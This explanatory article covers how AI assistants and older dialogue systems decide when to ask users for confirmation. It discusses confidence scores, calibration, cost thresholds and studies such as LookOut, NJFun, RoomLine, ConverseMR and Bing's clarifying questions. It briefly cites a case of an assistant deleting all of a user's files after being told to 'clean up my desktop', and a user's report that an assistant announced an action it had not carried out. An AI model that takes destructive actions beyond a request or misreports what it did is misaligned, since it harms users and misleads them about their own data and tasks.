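# When an AI assistant should check with its user: confidence scores and confirmation requests

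## Confidence scores, calibration and the basic rule for asking

AI assistants sometimes misunderstand a request or give a wrong answer. Many therefore produce a *confidence score*, a number or label that estimates how likely their answer or interpretation is to be right. Designers use the score to decide whether the assistant should go ahead or check with the user first. Designers of office software and telephone speech systems faced the same problem around 2000, and the arithmetic for deciding when to ask has changed little since.

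Suppose a user types "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday", and the calendar has meetings with two different Sams. The assistant can move the more likely meeting, move it and warn that it was unsure which Sam the user meant, ask, or decline and leave the user to open the calendar. A wrong guess would cause some embarrassment and a few emails. OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave gives a worse case, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

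In a *confirmation request*, the assistant asks the user to approve or reject something it has understood, answered or done. The request is explicit if the assistant stops for a reply ("Do you mean Sam Okafor?") and implicit if it repeats what it understood while moving on, so that the user can object ("Moving your meeting with Sam Okafor. What time on Thursday?"). In a *clarifying question*, the assistant asks for missing information before it answers or acts ("Which Sam?"). A *permission prompt* is a confirmation request shown before an agent (an assistant that can act on files, accounts or machines) takes one particular action.

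*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, lists four things a question may seek: a goal, evidence, a preference or authorization. It requires systems to verify authorization rather than infer it from the user's behaviour. An assistant that is 99% sure its user would agree to a deletion still does not have the user's agreement. The calculation below can therefore settle whether to ask "Which Sam?", but where the user or an employer has reserved a decision, the assistant has to ask, whatever its confidence score.

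### Where a confidence score comes from

In older systems, the score came from a component with one narrow job, such as a speech recogniser that returned its best guess at the words and a score for how well they fitted the sound. Language models do many jobs, and engineers get a score from them in three main ways.

One way to get a confidence score is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns each a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.73. Researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, so the cube root here brings the figure back to 0.9 (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in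 LLM Evaluation*). Outsiders may not be able to use this method, because many current proprietary models don't expose token probabilities (Derner, 2026, *CATWAY*).

Anyone can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a confident model should give stable answers. But a model may also repeat the same mistake all ten times, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

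The easiest method is to ask the model to write out a score, such as "80%". This is *stated confidence*, which papers call verbalized confidence. It works with any model, but the wording of the prompt affects the score, and according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. At worst, the score is uninformative. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), Pathak and Krishna showed six open models pictures of a simulated robot dropping things and asked for the cause. One model stated 50 for every dropped object, and another stated 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

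Researchers have not settled which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons. Stated confidence did better than sampled probabilities in one, token probabilities did better for less common questions in another, and agreement between samples did better than stated confidence in the third. The ranking can even flip for the same answers when the method of measurement changes, so designers have little choice but to test the candidates on their own assistant.

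### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score is both calibrated and discriminating, though a score can have one property without the other. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

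Here are three invented assistants. Each answers 20 questions and gets 16 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 20 | 16 of 20 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 99% on 16 answers | 16 of 16 | No | 1.00 |
| | 95% on 4 answers | 0 of 4 | | |
| C | 90% on 10 answers | 9 of 10 | Yes | 0.66 |
| | 70% on 10 answers | 7 of 10 | | |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which four answers are wrong. Assistant B expresses high confidence in every answer, yet anyone who knew its scoring habits could identify all four errors. Assistant C is calibrated, and its scores help a little in telling right answers from wrong ones.

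The *Brier score* combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer stated at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if wrong. If 90% of such answers are right, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Stating 99% for the same answers would raise the average to 0.098, so overstating confidence worsens the score. In the table, A scores 0.16, B 0.18 and C 0.15. B has the worst Brier score even though its confidence scores can be used to identify every error, which is a reason to look at discrimination separately.

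The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by stating probabilities they didn't believe. (His version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.) He also checked calibration on 85 forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain followed only 7% of those below 20%, but people using them needed to rescale the probabilities.

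Developers of language models seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

### The rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant has understood the request correctly, *L* the number of minutes an error wastes for the user, and *c* the number of minutes the user spends on a confirmation request. Users do not notice every mistake, so let *r* be the *catch rate*, the share of errors that the user notices and rejects when asked to confirm.

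If the assistant acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the average cost is

(1 − *p*)*L*.

If it asks, the user pays *c* every time, and each error that slips past still costs *L*:

*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*.

The difference is what the question buys. It saves (1 − *p*)*rL* on average and costs *c*, so asking pays when (1 − *p*)*rL* is larger than *c*. Rearranged, asking pays when

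*p* < 1 − *c*/(*rL*).

Suppose that moving the wrong meeting leads to ten minutes of apologies and rebooking, and that answering a confirmation question takes half a minute. If the user catches every error when asked, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. If the user catches half of them, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.5/5, or 90%. The threshold is lower for a careless user, who may seem to need more protection, because each question prevents fewer errors. At a catch rate of 5% the threshold reaches zero, and no question can be expected to save more time than it takes.

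The amount (1 − *p*)*rL* is the *value of information*, which is how much getting an answer first improves the expected result, before subtracting the loss from asking. It is easy to compute here but much harder for open-ended requests, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate it for those.

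With *r* = 1 and *L* = 1 the formula becomes *p* < 1 − *c*, which is essentially Chow's classical 1970 rule for when an automatic classifier should withhold an answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a score therefore only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

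Many later versions still assume a perfect human reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, assumes that reviewers never err and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work. That assumption matters a lot when the reviewer is a user in a hurry. People are prone to *over-reliance*, accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and to *approval fatigue*, paying less attention after approving many requests in a row. Because of fatigue, the catch rate *r* depends on how often the assistant has already asked. If constant questions lower the catch rate from 50% to 20%, the threshold in the example drops from 90% to 75%, and many of those questions were not worth asking. Some measurements of catch rates in practice come from the permission prompts of coding agents.

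Users also make the opposite mistake and reject something that was correct. Let *f* be the share of correct interpretations they reject and *W* the time each such rejection wastes. Asking now costs an extra *pfW*, and it pays when

*p* < (*rL* − *c*)/(*rL* + *fW*).

If users wrongly reject one correct interpretation in ten and lose five minutes each time, the threshold falls from 95% to about 90% for the user who catches every error, and from 90% to about 82% for the one who catches half.

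The same calculation covers the other two options from the opening example, warning the user and declining. Suppose a warning takes six seconds to read and leads the user to catch 20% of errors, while a question takes 30 seconds and leads them to catch 50%. Declining takes three minutes, because the user does the job by hand. Ignoring false rejections, the policy that loses the least time on average is to act when confidence is above 95%, act with a warning between about 87% and 95%, ask between 50% and 87%, and decline below 50%. These figures are invented, and different ones would move the boundaries, but the order of the bands is typical.

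### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a working assistant that used this kind of reasoning. Eric Horvitz developed it at Microsoft Research as an addition to the Outlook mail and calendar program. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. The classifier's first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to help, or went ahead and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

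Horvitz chose among the three by expected utility. Each action gets a value between 0 and 1 for the case where the user wants the service and another for the case where the user does not, and the system weights the two by their probabilities. Take these invented values:

| | User wants it | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, acting is worth *p*, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8*p*. Doing nothing is best below 40%, asking is best from 40% to 75%, and acting is best above that. Asking is best in the middle range because an unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted appointment. If the user does want the appointment, though, it is better to make it without asking first.

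The thresholds were meant to change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and falls when the user is rushed, because a missed chance to help does more harm. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut also avoided some questions by doing only the part of the job it could do correctly. If it could not work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick the day.

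Horvitz reported no trial of whether users welcomed the questions, so LookOut is evidence that the method can run in real software, but not that it works better than a simpler one. LookOut also treated each email as a separate decision. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) argues that models of this kind do not extend to long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil every later step.

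### Fallible answers and unequal errors

A user's answer to a clarifying question may be wrong or unhelpful. Pathak and Krishna accounted for this in calculating when their robot, which must choose a repair after a failure, should ask for help. The penalty is 1 unit for the right repair, 11 in total for the wrong one, and 3 for a question. Their scripted human names the true cause 80% of the time, is no help 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 for acting on that diagnosis and 5.4 for asking. If it is right 80% of the time, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8. The robot should therefore ask when its chance of being right is below about 59%. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 unit and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

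Some errors are also more harmful than others, so the confidence threshold for acting should depend on the kind of error. Derner's CATWAY, a program that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse, assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 5 to an ambiguous one and 3 to an impossible one. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is safe, the robot executes it only when the chance that it is safe exceeds 18/19, about 95%. The threshold falls to 83% if the only doubt is what the person meant, and to 67% if it is whether the job can be done.

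In text-only tests with three small language models, CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average penalty for errors and questions was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two plain prompts and an unguarded agent. The comparison somewhat favours CATWAY, because Derner had fitted it on 432 labelled instructions and the others had seen none.

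### When the score is off

In the example of the meeting with Sam, an error takes the user ten minutes to fix, a question takes half a minute, and the user catches every error, so the threshold for asking is 95%. If a model's confidence score is always 95% but it is right only 80% of the time, the score never falls below the threshold and the assistant never asks. If the score were accurate, acting without asking would lose the user half a minute on average. It actually loses them two minutes, four times as long as a question would take. Over a hundred such requests, the user fixes 20 errors instead of the expected five and loses 200 minutes instead of 50.

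A designer with records of past answers can correct this by treating the model's 95% as 80%, but the correction may not work for other kinds of task. Derner cites research in which such corrections, fitted on one kind of task, made calibration worse in about a third of the cases where they were applied to another.

Rescaling cannot add discrimination to a score that lacks it, though. Suppose each question to the user of the three invented assistants takes a minute and a half, which puts the threshold at 85%. Acting on all 20 answers without asking loses 40 minutes to four errors. Assistant A, which scores every answer at 80%, asks every time, which takes 30 minutes. C asks about its ten doubtful answers and lets one error through, for a total of 25 minutes. B never asks if its scores are taken at face value, and so loses the full 40 minutes. Once the designer has learned that B's "95%" means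 "wrong", B asks only four times, which takes 6 minutes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too harsh for deciding when to ask, because relabelling the scores can fix poor calibration, at least while the tasks stay the same, whereas a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones leaves only the choice between always asking and never asking.

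Coarse scores cause a related problem. Derner also tried basing the robot's decision only on a vote among ten sampled answers, and the votes were often unanimous. The policy then depends on how much confidence a unanimous vote represents. Under Derner's formula, the robot acts only if that confidence is roughly 89% or more. For two of the six model set-ups, the fitted value was below this threshold, and the robot never executed a clear instruction.

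A designer could also tell the model the penalties and let it decide whether to ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models, which could answer a multiple-choice question alone or consult an expert and lose points. At the highest penalty, a model scored lower with a correct expert answer than with a wrong answer of its own, yet the models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. Similarly, one of Pathak and Krishna's models asked for help on every dropped object, whether the penalty for asking was 1 unit or 10.

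In a separate task, You and colleagues had a simple outside rule make the choice for the models by comparing the expected scores. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question, where a correct answer earns one point. The rule did just as well when it used only each model's average accuracy, so in that test the question-by-question confidence scores added nothing to the gain from comparing expected scores.

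## NJFun: a telephone guide that learned when to confirm

To set a threshold for asking, a designer has to know how often the system is right at each confidence score and how much trouble a question causes. Designers of telephone information services in the 1990s had little data on either, and their speech recognisers often got the caller's words wrong. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) reports tests of an Italian railway service that understood only 51% of sentences correctly in one trial and 59% in another.

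A service like that has to check what it has recognised, but designers disagreed about how often. Frequent confirmation makes calls longer, yet some callers like even unnecessary confirmation because it reassures them that the system has understood them. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to settle the question with data. They built NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, had it choose at random whether to confirm, and recorded which calls succeeded. They used those records to calculate when it should confirm.

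### Explicit and implicit confirmation

*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a caller asking a Dutch timetable service for a train to Swalmen. The system can confirm the station explicitly ("Do you want to go to Swalmen?") or implicitly ("When do you want to travel to Swalmen?"). The implicit form saves a turn if the station is right, but otherwise the caller has to correct the assumed station instead of answering the question, which confuses people.

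Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of their railway service, one with explicit confirmation and one with implicit confirmation. In a call to the explicit version, the recogniser recognised Torino as Trento. The system asked "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" and, after a "no", went through the cities one at a time. In a call to the implicit version, the recogniser recognised Milano as Merano, and the system asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano for Rome. The caller had to correct the departure city to Milano and also give the time.

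Twenty people who had never used a computerised telephone service tried both versions, and so did 15 members of the laboratory's staff.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| First-time callers who got their information | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| Average call | 20 turns, 5 min 15 s | 11 turns, 3 min 20 s |
| Staff who got their information | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average call | 21 turns, 5 min 9 s | 11 turns, 2 min 59 s |

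Whether the explicit version is better depends on how much a failed call matters. Dividing the length of a call by the success rate gives the talking time per successful call. For first-time callers, this is about 6 minutes 45 seconds with the explicit version and 6 minutes 30 seconds with the implicit one. For staff, it is 5 minutes 20 seconds and 3 minutes 35 seconds. If callers can simply ring again after a failed call, the implicit version saves first-time callers a little time and staff much more. But a caller who sets off for the wrong train loses far more time than the implicit version saves.

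The two versions also differed in other ways. The explicit one answered questions about train services, which lengthened its calls, and it continued when recognition failed. The implicit one referred the caller to a human operator after three requests to repeat. So the form of confirmation explains only part of the gap, and these trials don't show how much.

The Dutch recordings can't show whether explicit or implicit confirmation corrects errors more often. Krahmer and colleagues had 20 people make 120 calls to two timetable services, one that always confirmed explicitly and one that mostly confirmed implicitly. They found problems in 116 of 327 explicit checks (35%) and in 29 of 116 implicit ones (25%). A "problem" here means that the value was already wrong when the system asked about it, because of a recognition error or a bad default, such as assuming that the caller wanted to travel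 today. The percentages therefore measure how often each system had an error to correct. The services also had different voices and prompt lengths. Krahmer and colleagues left out the exchanges in which a caller accepted a wrong value, so their figures can't give a catch rate.

The recordings do show how people object to a wrong confirmation. 57% of callers said "no" after a wrong explicit check, but only 15% did after a wrong implicit one, although 92% of the replies to the implicit ones contained a correction. These replies were twice as long, at about seven words on average, and more often had an unusual word order. Software that detects only the word "no" would miss most objections to an implicit confirmation.

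Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, did count the errors that callers left uncorrected. He used 449 calls to RoomLine, a telephone service for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. When RoomLine explicitly confirmed a wrong value, callers corrected it in 250 of 279 cases, or 90%. When it confirmed a wrong value implicitly, they corrected it at once in 111 of 229 cases, or 48%.

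The gap is smaller than it looks, because callers ignored many errors that made no difference to them. If RoomLine wrongly noted that a caller wanted a whiteboard, for example, the caller could still book a suitable room. Callers let 118 errors pass after an implicit confirmation. They corrected 49 of these later in the call, and nearly all of those 49 had interfered with the booking. Only 14 errors that mattered were never corrected.

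Callers rejected a correct value in none of 1,159 explicit checks and 2 of 554 implicit ones. They gave some form of "no" to 72% of the wrong explicit checks, but the recogniser returned a "no" for only 61%. A telephone system's confirmation request can fail even when the caller has noticed the error, because the same recogniser has to process the answer.

These catch rates explain why designers usually reserve explicit confirmation for doubtful values. If an uncaught error adds ten turns to the call and an explicit question takes one turn more than an implicit one, the explicit question's better catch rate makes up for the extra turn when confidence is below about 76%.

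### How NJFun learned when to confirm

NJFun needed three items from a caller: a type of activity, a town and a time of day. In one call, the caller asked in a single sentence for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning. NJFun accepted "wineries" without checking, asked "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?", confirmed the morning in the same way, and found a winery. It had no implicit confirmation, so once it had a value for an item, it either confirmed the value explicitly or moved on.

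Singh and colleagues described each moment of a call by a few facts, including which item NJFun was working on, whether the recogniser's confidence was low, medium or high, whether the last question had allowed a free or only a restricted answer, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Trouble is worth recording because errors cluster. Krahmer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a recogniser got 16% of utterances wrong after a success but 44% wrong immediately after an error, probably because people over-articulate once they notice a mistake.

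The designers made the three confidence bands by dividing the recogniser's raw scores into groups of about equal size, so "low" meant the bottom third of scores rather than a particular probability of being right. The scores did not need to be calibrated, because NJFun would learn from its calls how far to rely on each band.

The description allowed 62 states. In 20 of them the right action was obvious, and the designers set it in advance. In each of the other 42, NJFun had two possible actions. In 30 of these states the choice was whether to confirm, and in 12 it was whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a more restrictive one ("Please say the name of the town or city that you are interested in"). A policy specifies one action for each of the 42 states, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

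Testing each policy separately was infeasible, so 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version of NJFun that chose at random whenever it had a choice. Each caller had the same six tasks, such as finding a museum near Morristown for a rainy afternoon. A call earned a reward of +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. Every call contained several random choices, so it provided evidence about many policies at once.

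Singh and colleagues then used *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for learning from rewards which actions work best. They first counted what followed each choice. If NJFun had confirmed a medium-confidence town 20 times and the caller had said "yes" 16 times, the estimated chance of a "yes" in that state was 80%. Next they computed a value for every choice, written *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. As the reward comes only at the end of a call, the value of an earlier choice is the average value of the states it leads to, assuming that NJFun chooses as well as possible from then on:

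*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*).

Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the estimated chance of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, the sum is over all the states that might come next, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. In an example with invented numbers, and success rates in place of rewards, callers asked to confirm the town say "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Calls succeed 75% of the time after a "yes" and 40% of the time after a "no", so confirming is worth 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. If calls succeed 60% of the time when NJFun moves on without confirming, it should confirm. A computer repeats the calculation for all states until the values settle, and the learned policy is to take the action with the higher value in each state.

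The resulting policy began with an open-ended question and asked more restrictive ones when it had to ask again. It confirmed mainly at lower confidence, but the cut-off varied. It stopped confirming the activity only in the top confidence band, but sometimes stopped confirming the town and the time in lower bands, depending on the type of question and whether there had been earlier problems in the call. The policy also did not always follow a clean cut-off. In the winetasting call, which used this policy, NJFun confirmed both Lambertville and the morning even though the recogniser's confidence in each was high.

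The reward may explain some of that caution. It did not depend on the length of the call, so asking a question lowered NJFun's expected reward only if it made success less likely, for instance because the recogniser misheard the caller's "yes". A designer who also penalised longer calls would expect fewer confirmations.

### Did the learned policy work?

For the test, 21 other AT&T employees made 124 calls to a version of NJFun that used the learned policy. It completed 64% of the tasks, up from 52% with random choices, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, when the usual threshold is 0.05). A more lenient measure, which gave partial credit when NJFun's search was too broad but not wrong, rose from 1.72 to 2.18 on a scale from −1 to 3, a significant gain (*p* = 0.029).

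None of the callers' five satisfaction ratings changed significantly with the new version. On a five-point scale, their agreement that it was easy to find what they wanted went from 3.38 to 3.39, and their willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72. Fewer callers gave very good or very bad ratings than before, which Singh and colleagues could not explain.

The gain came entirely from the later calls. In the last four tasks, when callers had some practice, completion rose from 46% with random choices to 69% with the learned policy. In the first two tasks it fell from 66% to 55%, though a fall of that size could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits practised callers, since most of the training calls came from people who had already made two. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of practice can't be separated from differences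 between the tasks. With random choices, callers did worse in the last four tasks than in the first two, and practice is unlikely to explain that. The later tasks may have been harder, leaving more room for a better policy to help.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. A designer would rather know whether the learned policy beats a simple rule such as "always confirm". Singh and colleagues never ran such rules as separate systems. They searched the 311 training calls for ones where the random choices matched a given rule from start to finish, and they also estimated each rule's success from the model of the callers underlying the *Q* values.

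| Policy | Matching calls completed | Completion predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 10 of 12 | 77% |
| Free questions, always confirm | 7 of 11 | 66% |
| Free questions, never confirm | 6 of 15 | 53% |
| Restrictive questions, always confirm | 1 of 5 | 50% |
| Restrictive questions, never confirm | 5 of 11 | 54% |

Each policy had only 5 to 15 calls, so a few unusually successful or unsuccessful ones could reorder the whole table. The learned policy did not differ significantly from the rule most similar to it, always confirming after free questions (*p* = 0.30). Confirming seems to help after free questions and not after restrictive ones, as one might expect, because a restricted answer is easier to recognise. But the evidence that it does not help after restrictive questions includes a policy with five calls.

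The table also overstates the learned policy's performance. The policy completed 83% of its matching calls and had a predicted rate of 77%, but it completed only 64% in the real test. Results usually fall short of the estimate when a procedure picks the best-looking of many options and evaluates it on the same data. The predicted rate for always confirming after free questions was 66%, so NJFun's results do not establish that selective confirmation beats constant confirmation. They do show that a few hundred calls were enough to produce a usable policy without anyone setting a threshold by hand.

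### RavenClaw and thresholds set by hand

Most designers continued to set thresholds by hand. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Error Handling in the RavenClaw Dialog Management Framework*, give two reasons why learning like NJFun's had not spread to large practical systems. The number of states grows very fast as the task gets bigger, and a policy learned for one service can't be reused for another, so each new service needs its own training calls.

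RavenClaw, a toolkit for building spoken assistants, attached a separate small decision process to each item of information, such as the start time of a booking. The process could accept the value, confirm it implicitly or confirm it explicitly. The designer rated how good or bad each action would be if the value was right and if it was wrong, and RavenClaw calculated the thresholds from those ratings. LookOut worked in the same way, and its developer, Eric Horvitz, sat on Bohus's thesis committee. Bohus and Rudnicky hoped to learn the ratings from data later, and to share what they learned between similar items and between services.

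While Bohus was collecting his data, RoomLine accepted a value at a confidence above 0.8, confirmed it implicitly between 0.5 and 0.8, confirmed it explicitly below 0.5, and rejected what it had recognised below 0.3. To gather data, it ignored these thresholds in one decision out of five and chose at random. For Let's Go, a bus information service for the general public in Pittsburgh, the designers dropped the thresholds and had the system confirm everything explicitly. Many people called from noisy places, and Let's Go misunderstood 28% of what callers said, compared with 17% for RoomLine. Despite these confirmations, it completed only 52% of its calls, compared with 75% for RoomLine. Noise and a more varied public could explain the lower completion rate, so it is not evidence against explicit confirmation.

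Bohus's counts give some reason to doubt RoomLine's scores. Of the values that RoomLine confirmed implicitly, 29% were wrong, against 19% of those it confirmed explicitly. If the scores had worked as intended, the implicitly confirmed values should have been right more often. The mix of items may be responsible, because RoomLine never used implicit confirmation for commands such as "help". Still, a designer who saw those figures would want to check the thresholds item by item, as NJFun's learning procedure did.

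### Whether speech confidence scores find errors

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since then, but their confidence scores are still poor at identifying individual errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran 90 English recordings through nine recognisers, including Amazon's, Google's and Whisper, and marked every word that scored below a threshold as a suspected error. They chose the best threshold for each transcript in hindsight, which no working system could do. Even then, depending on the recogniser, only 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered only 36% to 64% of the errors.

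The scores were informative, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But most words are right, so if even a small share of them get low scores, there are many false alarms. At Whisper's rates, a transcript of 1,000 words with 80 errors would have about 90 marked words, 43 of them errors and 47 correct, and the other 37 errors would go unmarked. The best threshold also varied, from an average of 0.55 for one recogniser to 0.94 for another, and for Whisper it varied a good deal between transcripts.

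Kuhn and colleagues then tested whether the marks help people. Thirty-six German speakers corrected transcripts while the recording played, and they could not go back. They removed 47% of the errors with no marks, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. With the sparser underlining, people were more likely to change a marked word than an unmarked one, so the marks directed their attention but did not lead to better transcripts. Ten of the 16 people who commented on the marks found them irritating.

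These results are less damaging for a telephone guide than for a transcript editor, partly because the guide has to check only three items rather than hundreds of words. If half of the marked words are wrong, a quick "Did you say Lambertville?" about a marked town is also well worth the caller's time under the threshold rule. The missed errors are more serious, since a system that confirms only low-scoring values would act on roughly half of its mistakes without asking. Implicitly confirming the high-scoring values gives the caller a chance to catch some of those mistakes.

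### Acting first and offering undo

*Say It or Grab It* (Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes ConverseMR, a mixed-reality assistant that combines a hand-set confidence threshold with something close to implicit confirmation. A headset shows virtual panels in the user's real surroundings, and the user can rearrange them by voice, for example by asking for a recipe to follow them to the fridge. A language model turns the command into precise instructions and rates its confidence in its interpretation. If confidence is above 80%, ConverseMR makes the change at once, announces it in speech and text, and lets the user undo it. If confidence is lower or the command has several possible meanings, it asks a clarifying question first.

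Undo makes errors easy to reverse, so the assistant can act without asking at a lower level of confidence. Users can fix a misplaced panel in a few seconds, whereas an error by the railway service might have made a caller miss a train. The announcement also differs from a telephone system's implicit confirmation because users can see the result as well as hear about it.

In a study with 24 people, 885 of 988 commands passed ConverseMR's confidence check, and the other 103 needed clarification. Users formally undid a change only 15 times, but they were dissatisfied much more often. After a change, their next command replaced what they had just asked for in 32% of cases, adjusted it further in 31%, and repeated the same command in 9%. Not all of these commands corrected errors, since some people had changed their minds after seeing the result. Still, participants reported spending more time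 correcting mistakes by voice than with manual controls (a median of 4.5 against 3 on a seven-point scale), and they liked having both methods best.

The announcement could also mislead. One participant complained that the assistant "says it is doing [the action], but it did not do it". Another asked for a panel to follow them while they moved. ConverseMR made it follow only when they were walking, but the participant had wanted it to stay with them all the time. Since the interpretation matched the words of the command, a stricter threshold might well not have triggered a question. The participant discovered the misunderstanding by watching the panel.

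## Clarifying questions in web search: useful when good, harmful when poor

A search engine can ask a question and show results at the same time, whereas a telephone guide like NJFun has to choose between asking and moving on. If someone types "Bellevue", the search engine can list pages about the city in Washington, the hospital in New York and other places with that name, and ask "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" above the list. The user can click an answer or ignore the question and read the results.

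Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was asking clarifying questions for millions of queries by 2020, and its logs record which ones people answer. Jie Zou and colleagues then ran experiments to test whether answering helps. All of this work used conventional search pages, and most of it was done before chat assistants were common.

### Which questions people answered on Bing

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a box between Bing's search bar and its results, with a clarifying question and two to five possible answers. Clicking an answer ran a new search. Bing showed the box for some ambiguous queries, which have several unrelated meanings, and some faceted ones, which have one meaning but many aspects. Someone who searches for the Idaho state flower, for example, may want its colour, its history or its scientific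 name. A search engine can instead mix results for the different possibilities, but then the user has to sort through them.

The researchers analysed 74.6 million showings of the box, covering 5.5 million different queries. They reported click rates relative to the average, so their figures don't show what share of people answered. Longer queries drew more clicks than short ones, and queries phrased as questions drew 64% more than others. Faceted queries drew about twice as many clicks as ambiguous ones. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query often dominates and the top results already cover it. In that case, most users have no reason to answer.

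Clicks also depended on the question's wording. Bing often asked the general question "What would you like to know about…?", which fits almost any query, but it drew far fewer clicks than "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?"

More clicks don't necessarily mean a better question, though. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, compared people's ratings of Bing's questions in two data sets. People rated "What would you like to know about…?" as "good" 94% of the time in one and 75% in the other. They rated "Who are you shopping for?", which appeared only in the first, as "good" 57% of the time. The researchers also concluded that short, ambiguous queries benefit most from a question, whereas clicks had been more common for long and faceted ones.

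Zamani and colleagues tested whether the box improved searches by looking for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result quickly or soon retyping a similar query. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the box than on Bing as a whole. The researchers warn that the comparison is not fully representative, because Bing did not show the box for many queries. People also chose whether to click, and they probably clicked when they saw an answer that suited them. The figure therefore can't show how much of the difference the questions caused.

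Three trained annotators judged Bing's clarifying-question boxes for 2,000 queries and rated 6.4% good, 86.5% fair and 7.1% bad. A fair box was acceptable but had at least one flaw, such as leaving out a likely meaning of the query.

### What good and poor questions do to a search

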